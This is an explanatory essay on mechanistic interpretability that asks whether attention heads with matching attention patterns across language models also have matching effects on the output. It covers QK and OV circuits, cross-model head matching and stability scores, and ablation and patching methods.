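# Attention Heads Across Language Models: Do Similar Attention Patterns Mean Similar Effects on the Output?

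## What an attention head does, and why attending alike is not acting alike

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. At each position in a text, the head gives a weight to that position and every earlier one, collects information from them in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the model's vector for the current position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still study, has 144 heads, and the largest models have thousands. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what computations a trained network performs, have named many heads and proposed a job for each.

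Much of that catalogue is based on where each head attends. Two heads, in the same model or different ones, can attend to the same words in nearly the same proportions. They may still affect the next-token prediction differently, because the trained weights that control this effect are separate from those that determine where a head attends.

### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries or more. It starts by looking up a vector for each token. From then on every position in the text carries a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds something back. A layer usually has two parts: a group of attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. If $x^0$ is the starting vector,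 then after $\ell$ layers the residual stream is

$$x^{\ell} = x^0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, and each $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is itself a plain sum over the heads of that layer.

To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final residual-stream vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives each vocabulary token a score, called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

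In an invented example, the text so far is "John and Mary reached the store, where John handed the keys to", and the next token can only be Mary, John or store. Their logits are 2, 1 and 0. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^0 = 1$, Mary has probability 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67.

The logits come from a sum followed by one matrix multiplication, so each head adds its own contribution to every logit. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out this decomposition term by term in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The decomposition ignores a rescaling step called layer normalisation, and it counts only what a head adds directly to the logits, leaving out its effects through later layers.

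### One head, step by step

The standard account of a head comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$. At the current position $i$ the head computes a query, $W_Q x_i$, and for each position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key, $W_K x_j$. The dot product of query and key gives an attention score, and softmax over all the available positions turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

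$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The head's attention pattern is the table of weights $A$, which has one row per position.

So far nothing has moved. The head now computes a value, $W_V x_j$, for each position, mixes the values using row $i$ of the pattern, and multiplies by $W_O$ to get back to the size of the residual stream:

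$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

That vector $h_i$ is what the head adds at position $i$. The matrices only ever act in pairs, so Elhage and colleagues merge them. $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK circuit, which sets the attention pattern, and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, which sets what the head writes once it attends to a position. (The word "circuit" has a second and larger sense, a set of components that work together, which comes up below.)

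Newer architectures complicate the formulas a little. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that with rotary position embeddings, the query and key maps change with position, so the scores depend on more than the residual stream. In grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, several heads share their key and value weights. The split into two circuits still holds, since each head keeps its own query and output weights.

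### Why the pattern does not fix what the head writes

The formula for $A$ does not include $W_{OV}$. Multiplying $W_O$ by −1 therefore leaves the head's attention pattern on the same input unchanged, but reverses the sign of every contribution the head makes to the logits. More generally, Elhage and colleagues describe which tokens a head moves information from as "completely separable" from what it reads there and how it writes it.

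They also describe a thought experiment in which a model runs twice, and the second run reuses the attention patterns recorded from every head in the first. If the model has attention heads but no MLPs, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. With the patterns fixed, only the OV circuits and the embeddings determine that function.

The separation produces visible mistakes in small models. Suppose one head in a one-layer model helps to complete "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". Its QK circuit attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep", and its OV circuit then raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay". Once the head has attended to "keep", its output no longer depends on the current word, so it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found that such errors were common in their one-layer models.

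In the invented sentence, two heads each put 0.9 of their attention on "Mary" and collect too little from the other positions to matter. With an attention weight of 1 on "Mary", head A's OV circuit would add 1.11 to Mary's logit, and head B's would subtract 1.11. With the actual weight of 0.9, A adds about 1 and B subtracts about 1.

| | Attention on "Mary" | Logits for Mary, John, store | Probability of Mary |
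|---|---|---|---|
| Neither head | – | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 |
| With head A | 0.9 | 3, 1, 0 | 0.84 |
| With head B | 0.9 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.42 |

With head B, the model can no longer choose between Mary and John, even though a plot would show identical attention patterns for the two heads.

Heads that attend alike can differ in the size of their effects as well as the sign. Ferrando and colleagues note that attention weights alone don't reflect the magnitude of the vectors they multiply, so a head can give a position a weight of 0.9 and add almost nothing from it to the output.

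Trained heads with matching patterns may still usually have similar effects, because training fits all four matrices together and might tie certain patterns to certain effects. There is some evidence that it does. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, Elhage and colleagues judged that 10 were copying heads, which raise the probability of the tokens they attend to. They based this on the eigenvalues of the heads' OV circuits, which they call strong evidence but not proof. A guess that one of those heads promotes "Mary" when it attends to "Mary" would usually be right. Some trained heads instead suppress the token they attend to. Only experiments can show how often the pattern predicts the effect.

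### Three claims about two heads

When someone says that two heads are "the same", they may mean any of these:

1. **Same attention.** On the same prompts, the two attention patterns are close, by some numerical measure of closeness.
2. **Same effect on the output.** On the same prompts, the two heads change the next-token distribution in the same direction and by similar amounts.
3. **Same circuit role.** The two heads play the same part in a larger computation, given what feeds them and what reads from them.

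Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, but a later claim can be true even when an earlier one is false. Heads A and B attend alike but have opposite effects. Two heads could also have the same effect while attending differently, if one raised "Mary" by attending to "Mary" and the other by attending to a later "she".

The term "circuit role" uses "circuit" in its larger sense. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation whose nodes are components, such as heads and MLPs, and whose edges are the flow of information between them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes how heads in different layers cooperate, with one head adding information to the residual stream that a later head uses for its own output. According to Elhage and colleagues, the earlier head's output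 can enter the later head's queries or keys, which changes where the later head attends, or its values, which changes what the later head moves.

Two heads can have the same attention pattern and the same effect but play different roles. For example, heads P and Q might both put 0.9 of their attention on "Mary" and add 1 to Mary's logit in the sentence above. An earlier head has marked "John" as a repeated name, and P attends to the unmarked name. Q attends to whichever name comes right after "and". If the sentence instead opened with "Mary and John", P would still attend to Mary, but Q would switch to John. On the original sentence, comparing patterns and outputs could not distinguish the two heads, but disabling the earlier head would.

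Kamath and colleagues traced a chain of this sort in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". It does this using induction heads, which respond to a repeated token by attending to the token that followed it last time and making that token more likely. An earlier analysis had shown that information passed from the first "Sally" to the output, but not why the heads attended there. The researchers found that other heads had first copied the information that "Sally" is an aunt's name onto the "Sally" position. The later heads matched on this information, along with a more general tendency to attend to names. When the researchers suppressed the aunt's-name information on the key side of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunt names. They caution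 that their labels describe what a head does on the prompt under study, and they do not expect it to do only that elsewhere.

### Why heads get their names from their patterns

*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes the attention map as the half of a head that anyone can plot and read directly, and the OV side as the opaque half, because the vectors it carries have no coordinates that a person could name. This is why labels such as "previous-token head" and "duplicate-token head" describe which tokens a head attends to.

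Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, complain that methods for finding circuits use attention patterns to make "sweeping statements" about what heads do. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied heads that attend to the preceding token and called this behaviour a "necessary but not sufficient" condition for establishing their function. That caution seems warranted, because Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a small four-layer model and found that heads sharing previous-token attention largely write to different subspaces of the residual stream.

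Labels based on attention patterns have other problems. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, assigned roles to 1,088 heads using attention statistics and separately scored whether each head's OV circuit copies. Halving or doubling the thresholds changed between 7% and 35% of the labels. Between 35% and 63% of heads were "sinks", which put most of their attention on the marker at the start of the text. At those rates, two heads drawn at random would both be sinks about 12% to 40% of the time, and we could infer very little from their matching patterns about what either head contributes.

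### Carrying a finding from one model to another

Trott asks what a circuit found in GPT-2 tells us about any other language model, and on what basis. One obstacle to transferring such a result is that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Head 1 of layer 3 in one model has no special connection to head 1 of layer 3 in another, even if both models have the same design and training data, so researchers have to decide which heads correspond. They can't do this by comparing OV matrices entry by entry because, as Elhage and colleagues explain, the residual stream has no fixed set of axes. One could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Attention patterns don't have this problem because their rows and columns are token positions, which are the same for any two models that split the text the same way. Bali and colleagues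 chose patterns for this reason. The choice is sensible, but it means that a match between models is usually, at first, evidence only that the heads attend alike.

Such comparisons are motivated by the hope of universality, the hypothesis that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed it for vision models, on evidence the paper called anecdotal. If universality holds in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of features and look them up in each new model. If it mostly fails, they would have to pick a handful of important models and study each from scratch. The paper also warned that similar activity can hide important differences, since a fur detector and a dog detector will fire on many of the same images. Likewise, two heads with similar attention patterns may do different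 things. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where models converge on similar algorithms, from strong universality, where their internal representations also converge. They find decent support for the weak form, partly from recurring attention patterns, but judge the evidence for the strong form fragile.

Universality is a hypothesis about independently trained models, meaning models that start from different random weights. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), for instance, uses five GPT-2 models trained from scratch, and Bali and colleagues train "refits", which share a design and a dataset and differ only in the random seed. A fine-tuned model instead starts from the finished weights of a base model and is trained a little further, so its heads keep their places and much of their behaviour, and any resemblance to the base model's heads is mostly inherited. *Emergent Structure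 in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares 67 open models from 38 families. Profiles of how attention spreads over heads agreed most between a model and a version trained from it, and least between unrelated models. For profiles over the tokens of a document, each model's profile agreed strongly (0.87) with the consensus of the others on the same document and hardly at all (0.02) with the consensus on a different one. Some of the similarity between patterns in unrelated models therefore comes from the models being given the same text.

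Even when two models give the same answers, a head that matters in one may have no counterpart in the other. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* compares how models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters decide which of two numbers is larger. Models in the Qwen family used a consistent circuit in which a few localised heads wrote the relevant signal. In models from other families, the information was spread across many components and available much earlier.

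## How heads in different models are matched by attention pattern

Heads with the same number in two models do not necessarily match. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order does not matter. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the form that transformer code uses, which sets the heads' outputs side by side and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Reordering the heads, and the blocks of the output matrix to match, does not change the function the layer computes. Nothing in training leads two runs to the same ordering. GPT-2 small, with 12 heads in each of 12 layers, has 479,001,600 equivalent orderings per layer and about $10^{104}$ for the whole model.

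Layers can't be reordered in this way, because each one depends on the output of earlier layers. But layer numbers don't correspond between models of different depth, so researchers often compare layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 16 of 32 with layer 40 of 80.

### One word, two models, 1,024 heads

Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, so their grids of heads can be laid on top of each other. Bar-Shalom and colleagues did this for a task in which both models wrote an overview of a restaurant from a structured record. The record showed the restaurant closed on Mondays, with hours that varied through the week. Both models wrote that it opened every day from Monday to Sunday at the same times. At the word "Sunday", the researchers computed one number per head, borrowed from a hallucination detector called Lookback Lens:

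$$\rho = \frac{\bar{A}_p}{\bar{A}_p + \bar{A}_r}$$

Here $\bar{A}_p$ is the head's average attention to a token of the prompt, and $\bar{A}_r$ is its average attention to a token of the response so far. A low ratio means the head attends mainly to what the model has already written, which Lookback Lens treats as a sign of hallucination.

For head 13 of layer 30, the ratio was close to its maximum in Llama-2-7B and close to zero in Mistral-7B. Across all 1,024 positions in the grid, the two models' ratios had a correlation of 0.04. The researchers then repeated the comparison for every hallucinated content word that the models shared and both encoded as a single token. For those 104 words, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never rose above 0.19.

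The ratio is a crude summary of an attention pattern. The two models had also written different text before reaching "Sunday", which would probably lower the correlation even between heads that did correspond. Still, the order of the layers is not arbitrary, so one might have expected some agreement from the layers alone, but there was hardly any.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also tried to correct the mismatch by pairing layers by relative depth, then pairing heads within those layers to minimize the total difference in their average ratios. They trained a simple hallucination detector on five models and tested it on a sixth, scoring it on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. This matching raised the average score from 51.5 to 57.1. Their own monitor, LEMON, gives the same output however the heads are ordered, and it scored 69.4, or 65.6 without the models' token probabilities.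 So attention maps contain information that carries over between models, but pairing heads on a single number recovers little of it.

### Matching on the whole pattern

Bali and colleagues match heads on their full attention patterns. They choose one training run of an architecture as the anchor and ask how closely each of its heads resembles some head in the other runs, which differ only in their random seed. The procedure has four steps:

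1. Take one prompt, a head $h$ in the anchor run, and a candidate head $h'$ in the same layer of another run. Flatten each attention pattern into a single long list of numbers and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists.
2. Do this for every prompt and average the results.
3. Do the same for every head in that layer of the other run, and keep the highest average.
4. Repeat with each of the other runs, and average the highest scores. This gives the head's stability.

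In symbols, with $P$ the set of prompts and $N$ the number of runs, of which $m$ is the anchor,

$$\bar{s}(h,h') = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\frac{A_h(p)\cdot A_{h'}(p)}{\lVert A_h(p)\rVert\,\lVert A_{h'}(p)\rVert}, \qquad S(h) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\ \max_{h' \text{ in run } n}\ \bar{s}(h,h')$$

Attention weights are never negative, so the similarity lies between 0 and 1. Because each row of a pattern sums to 1, a similarity of 1 means the patterns are identical.

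The order of steps 2 and 3 matters. Here are invented scores for one anchor head against three candidates:

| Candidate | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| c | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

Candidate c is the closest match on the first prompt, but a is the best match overall because it resembles the anchor head on both prompts. If the best average in a second run were 0.70, the anchor head's stability over the two runs would be 0.80.

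The procedure allows several heads in one run to match the same head in another. If the anchor's first layer has four heads that all attend to the preceding token, and another run has only one, all four can match that one head and count as stable. Bali and colleagues present the lack of a one-to-one assignment as a convenience, since it saves a matching step and gives a score that doesn't depend on head order. However, high stability means only that the other run has some head with a similar attention pattern, not that the two runs contain the same set of heads.

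### Results from 1,210 training runs

The study covers 26 architectures. Twenty-four are small models with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, trained with either of two optimisers. The other two are versions of the 12-layer GPT-2 small, one trained with each optimiser. Bali and colleagues trained 50 runs of each small architecture on 2 billion tokens of web text, and 5 runs of each GPT-2 version on 9 billion. They compared the heads on 100 prompts generated by ChatGPT, including recipes, diary entries and code snippets.

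Stability depended strongly on layer depth. In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again towards the end. Deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through the model.

Allowing a head to match any head in any layer raised the scores only slightly, as expected with more candidates. The best match for most heads was still at the same depth, though matches for middle-layer heads were spread more widely over neighbouring layers.

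When Bali and colleagues compared heads within a single model, they found the most redundant heads in the early and late layers and the most distinctive ones in the middle layers. This makes the stability of 1.0 in layer 1 less impressive, because if all the heads in a layer attend in much the same way, almost any of them will be a good match. A stability score needs to be compared with the similarity between two arbitrary heads in the same layer. By that standard, a middle-layer head that scores 0.75 may have a more clearly identified match than an early-layer head that scores 0.98.

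To test the effect of prompt length, the researchers had a language model generate 20 prompts of 50 words, along with versions of each cut to 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 words. Stability fell sharply as the prompts got longer, which they attribute to the greater variety of interactions between tokens in longer text. Some of the fall is probably arithmetic, as explained below.

**Weight decay.** Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all 18 architectures with more than two layers, but it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. (With only two layers, the correlation can only be 1 or −1.) The team therefore compared Adam with AdamW, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in all the attention-only models and in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs, but made little difference in the shallower models with MLPs. It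 barely changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Two labs could therefore train equally good models and find different amounts of agreement between their heads, just because they used different weight decay.

Heads vary a lot between runs, yet the runs perform alike. Bali and colleagues suggest this is because the residual stream, which collects the output of every layer, stays more similar across runs than the heads that feed it. They measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which calculates how similar a model's activations are for every pair of inputs, then compares the results between two models. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the CKA score, which is necessary for comparing models. The residual stream scored as more stable than the heads in every architecture. But the scores for heads are cosines between attention patterns, and a CKA score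 of 0.9 isn't on the same scale as a cosine of 0.9. The result is consistent with the idea that different sets of heads can add up to similar totals, but it doesn't quite establish it.

### From patterns to function

Bali and colleagues write that they "compare attention head functions using their attention score matrices". However, their stability score does not depend on the OV circuit, so it measures how often an attention pattern recurs. Concluding that a function recurs requires a further assumption.

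Two of their experiments do involve what heads write. In the first, they set each head's output to zero in the anchor model and measured how much perplexity rose. Within each layer, they then correlated this rise with the heads' stability. The correlations were small and noisy, each computed from only 8 to 16 heads, but they tended to become more negative in later layers. The paper concludes that unstable heads matter more in deeper layers. If this holds up, it is a problem for interpretability, because the heads most worth explaining would be the hardest to find again in another model.

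The experiment measures each head's importance with one number, the change in average prediction quality when that head is removed. This doesn't show whether two heads have similar effects. Removing either one could raise perplexity by the same amount even if one had been supplying names and the other closing brackets. The experiment also removes heads only from the anchor, so it never compares the result with removing the matched head in another run. To test whether heads with similar attention patterns have similar effects, a researcher would need to record which tokens each head makes more or less likely.

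The second experiment is an exploratory map of heads from all the architectures. For each head, the researchers computed the distance between every pair of its output vectors on a fixed set of prompts, then placed heads with similar tables of distances near one another. The heads grouped by relative depth more than by architecture. Although the map is based on outputs, it would put a head and its exact opposite in the same place, because multiplying every vector by −1 doesn't change the distances between them.

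### Other ways to compare patterns

Cosine similarity is only one choice. Clark, Khandelwal, Levy and Manning (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, compared the 144 heads of BERT, an early Google model that reads text in both directions. Their method treats each row of an attention pattern as a probability distribution and measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two heads' rows. For distributions $a$ and $b$ with midpoint $m = (a+b)/2$,

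$$\mathrm{JS}(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j a_j \log_2\frac{a_j}{m_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j b_j \log_2\frac{b_j}{m_j}$$

which is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows that share no position. They summed this over many tokens and drew the heads on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. Several clusters appeared, and heads from the same layer often sat near each other. Ferrando and colleagues trace the idea of the positional head to the same work, which found BERT heads that attend mostly to the current token, the one before it or the one after it.

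Later work often compares descriptions of attention patterns instead of comparing the patterns directly. Ivanitskiy, Diniz Behn and Wu Fung (2025) do this in *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models*. They run several language models on varied prompts, compute a set of handcrafted features for each attention pattern, and reduce the features to their main axes of variation. Each head becomes a cloud of points, one for each pattern it produced, and the distances between clouds determine where the heads sit on a common map. Users can look up a head, find others with similar attention patterns in the same model or a different one, and see where known classes of head fall. Bar-Shalom and colleagues cite the work as evidence that attention patterns recur across models, possibly in different layers and heads. The method doesn't use what a head writes, so closeness on the map reflects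 only similarity in attention patterns.

The features can also be learned. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) treats attention patterns from the StarCoder2 family of code models as images, trains a vision model on them, and clusters the results. Some clusters showed familiar patterns, such as vertical stripes, where a head attends heavily to a few individual tokens. One looked like the pattern of an induction head spread over several tokens. Others contained squares that recurred at different sizes in different heads, which the researchers believe nobody had documented before. Learned features can capture shapes that no one thought to define, but finding out what a head with such a pattern does takes a separate experiment.

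The choices made in clustering heads can make the results look more universal than they are. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) grouped the heads of two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, which are trained on sequences of amino acids instead of words, using the same attention features. For ESM-C, one standard criterion favoured three clusters and another favoured two. The researchers chose three because that separated heads that attend at a fixed distance from heads that attend to particular amino acids, which made the clusters easier to interpret. This is a reasonable way to organise the heads of one model, but it is weaker evidence that two models share the same types of head, because both the features and the number of clusters depended on the researchers' judgement.

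Another approach compares heads by their weights instead of their attention patterns, so the results don't depend on the choice of prompts. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces* (2026) argues that weights can reveal global properties of a model, while tests on specific inputs give insights that depend on those inputs. It builds on a score from Elhage and colleagues that uses the size of products of weight matrices to relate heads in different layers. Anthropic's visualisation tool *headvis* also plots heads by their query, key, output and value weights, alongside their attention patterns and scores for behaviours such as induction. These comparisons work well within one model, where all heads read from and write to the same residual stream. Comparing heads from separately trained models this way would first require aligning the models' residual streams.

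### What makes patterns look more alike than they are

Sink heads, which attend mostly to the first token, can score as nearly identical even when the rest of their attention differs. Suppose two such heads each give the first token 0.9 and spend the remaining 0.1 on different words. Their rows, over the first token and those two words, are (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1). The cosine similarity is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. Jensen-Shannon divergence shows the difference more clearly but is still small, at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a researcher drops the first token and rescales the rest of each row, the cosine similarity falls to zero.

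That correction doesn't work well for a head that puts 0.999 of its attention on the first token, because only noise is left to rescale. It's better to set such heads aside, and one way to find them is with the scores that *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) applies to a model with 192 heads. Three of the scores measure, over 50 passages of 64 tokens each, the share of each head's attention that goes to the start-of-text marker, to the preceding token, and to a window of five tokens. A fourth score picks out induction heads.

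**Positional heads.** A head that always attends to the preceding token has the same pattern on every text of a given length. Any two such heads will therefore match almost perfectly, even in different models and regardless of what they write to the residual stream. Simple heads like these tend to be in early layers. In the model from *Through the Bottleneck*, they formed in layers 1 to 5, while all five induction heads were in layer 12. Positional heads probably account for part of the high stability that Bali and colleagues found in early layers, but the size of their contribution is unclear because the layer averages combine heads of every kind.

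The induction result also points to a risk in matching heads by depth. Earlier work found induction heads spread over several layers. *Through the Bottleneck* suggests that its model's design, in which all the heads of a layer compute keys and values from one compressed vector, concentrates these heads in a single layer. If so, a search limited to the same relative depth in a model with a different design could miss their counterparts.

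**Short prompts.** A short prompt leaves heads few places to attend. At the first position there is only one option, so every head puts a weight of 1 on it, and at the second there are two. Compare a head that spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens with one that puts all of its attention on a single token at each position. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the cosine similarity of their patterns is

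$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}}{n}}$$

This is 0.68 at 5 tokens and 0.30 at 50 tokens, even though the heads behave the same way at both lengths. The drop in stability on longer prompts is therefore hard to interpret. Longer text may bring out real differences between training runs, as Bali and colleagues suggest, but it would also lower the similarity between unrelated heads. Comparing each match with randomly chosen heads from the same layer, on the same prompts, would separate the two explanations. *Attention Head Labels*, a set of personal notes on interpretability, recommends similar checks, such as testing whether clusters of heads remain once layer is taken into account and comparing them with simple positional baselines.

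Bali and colleagues compared runs that all used the same tokenizer, but models from different developers usually split text differently. Llama-2-7B splits "Wednesday" into "Wed", "nes" and "day", while Mistral-7B keeps it whole, so the two models produce attention tables of different sizes for the same sentence.

The usual fix is to merge tokens into words, adding up the attention that the pieces of a word receive and averaging the attention they give. This can inflate similarity, because a head that attends to "Wed" and one that attends to "day" become identical. It can also hide a real match. For example, suppose each model has a head that attends to the previous token. In Mistral-7B, "Wednesday" is one token, and the head there puts all its attention on the previous word. In Llama-2-7B, the word is split into three tokens, and only "Wed" attends to the previous word, while "nes" and "day"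 attend to pieces of "Wednesday" itself. After merging, the Llama row for "Wednesday" has a third of its weight on the previous word and two thirds on its own, so its cosine similarity with the Mistral row is only 0.45. Bar-Shalom and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only words that are single tokens in both models, which excludes most long or rare words. Comparing summary features instead of whole attention tables avoids the difference in size, but a feature such as "share of attention on the previous token" still measures something different when a token is a third of a word.

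## How a head's effect on the output is measured

A researcher can read a head's attention pattern from a single run of a model. The head's effect is harder to measure because it is the difference between the model's output and what that output would have been with the head removed or altered. The size of the difference depends on what replaces the head's output and whether later layers can respond to the replacement. Common methods differ in these choices and can give very different results for the same head.

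### The direct effect

The cheapest measure needs no second run. Multiplying one head's output by the unembedding matrix gives that head's own share of every logit. Write $h_n$ for what the head adds at the last position, $u_w$ for the row of $W_U$ belonging to token $w$, and $\sigma$ for the scale by which the final layer normalisation divides the residual stream. Then

$$\mathrm{DE}_h(w) = \frac{u_w^\top h_n}{\sigma}$$

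Ferrando and colleagues call this direct logit attribution. It treats $\sigma$ as fixed at its value in the ordinary run, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) do the same in *The Hydra Effect*. They also subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Other researchers report the difference between two logits, such as Mary's minus John's, in which any constant cancels.

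The direct effect can also be split by position. Position $j$ contributes $A_{nj}\,u_w^\top W_{OV}\,x_j/\sigma$, so the term for the position of "Mary" shows how much of the head's push towards "Mary" came from attending to that token.

The direct effect of an early head is a poor guide to its total effect on the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising "Prize". Removing the head breaks the prediction, even though the head's output need not directly raise "Prize". What a head writes at an earlier position has no direct effect on the prediction, because it can reach the last position only through another attention head.

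McGrath and colleagues found the same split in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, removing early layers greatly changed the output, though those layers had almost no direct effect on it.

Later layers also undo some of what earlier ones write. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector pointed partly against the previous layer's, typically with a cosine similarity between −0.3 and −0.15, and mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. They measured whole layers rather than individual heads, but the result suggests that an early head's direct effect can include a contribution that the next layer cancels. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern, so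 an early head's direct effect may be misleading in Llama 3 for a reason that doesn't apply in GPT-2, which makes the two harder to compare.

### The total effect, and what to put in the head's place

To capture everything a head does, a researcher replaces its output with some other vector $\tilde h$ and recomputes all the later layers:

$$\mathrm{TE}_h(w) = \mathrm{logit}_w(x \mid h \leftarrow \tilde h) - \mathrm{logit}_w(x)$$

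A negative value means that the head was supporting token $w$. Researchers usually replace the head's output with zeros (zero ablation), its average over a dataset (mean ablation) or its value on another prompt (resample ablation).

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for a head. If a head's output is large and nearly constant, later layers have adapted to that constant, and zeroing the head removes it along with anything specific to the prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that zeroing one last-layer head in the small model Pythia-160M sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even where the head's direct effect on that token was positive. Mean ablation keeps the constant. Resample ablation uses an output that the head produces on another prompt, but this adds noise because each donor prompt has its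 own content. McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 donor prompts.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that all three apply an uncontrolled amount of change. They studied individual neurons and directions, mostly in four models that judged statements true or false. Each prompt $x$ has a partner $x'$ with the opposite answer. If a component has activation $a(x)$ on one and $a(x')$ on the other, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$, then setting the activation to $v$ gives a dose of

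$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 is the ordinary run, 0 sets the activation to the midpoint between the two partners' values, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. Suppose a neuron has activation 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. Zeroing it gives a dose of −5 on the true statement and +5 on the false one. This moves the true statement's activation three times as far as the swap would, and moves the false statement's activation away from its partner's value. Zeroing therefore pushes both prompts towards "false". Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 for a particular pair.

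This problem also affects comparisons between heads. If two heads do the same job but one has a larger constant output, zero ablation will make them look different. Using the same mean or resample ablation for both heads, on the same prompts, reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

### Activation patching and path patching

Resample ablation is a crude form of activation patching. In activation patching, the researcher deliberately chooses the prompt that supplies the replacement values. Patching values from "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" locates the components that handle the landmark. Patching values from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate the components that handle the language.

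The choice of donor prompt matters when comparing matched heads. Heads P and Q from the first section both promote "Mary", but Q does so only because of the order of the names. If a researcher replaces each head's output with its output from the sentence with the names swapped, P still promotes "Mary" but Q promotes "John". With an unrelated donor prompt, support for "Mary" would probably fall by a similar amount for both heads, and the researcher would miss this difference.

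Patching can also be done in two directions. In noising, the researcher puts values from a corrupted prompt into the normal run to test whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. In denoising, the researcher puts values from the normal run into the corrupted one to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda show why the two can disagree. If a behaviour needs both A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either A or B is enough, noising only one doesn't break the behaviour, but denoising either one restores it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note the same difficulty with redundant heads, where removing one has little effect but removing both has a large effect.

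Ordinary patching lets a change spread through every later layer. Path patching restricts it to chosen routes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which worked out how GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary, describes the procedure for a sender head and a set of receivers:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and save the activations.
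2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the altered prompt. Hold every other head at its original value, but recompute the MLPs and layer normalisation. Save the values that the receivers would now take.
3. Run the original prompt a last time, giving the receivers those saved values, and measure the change in the logit difference.

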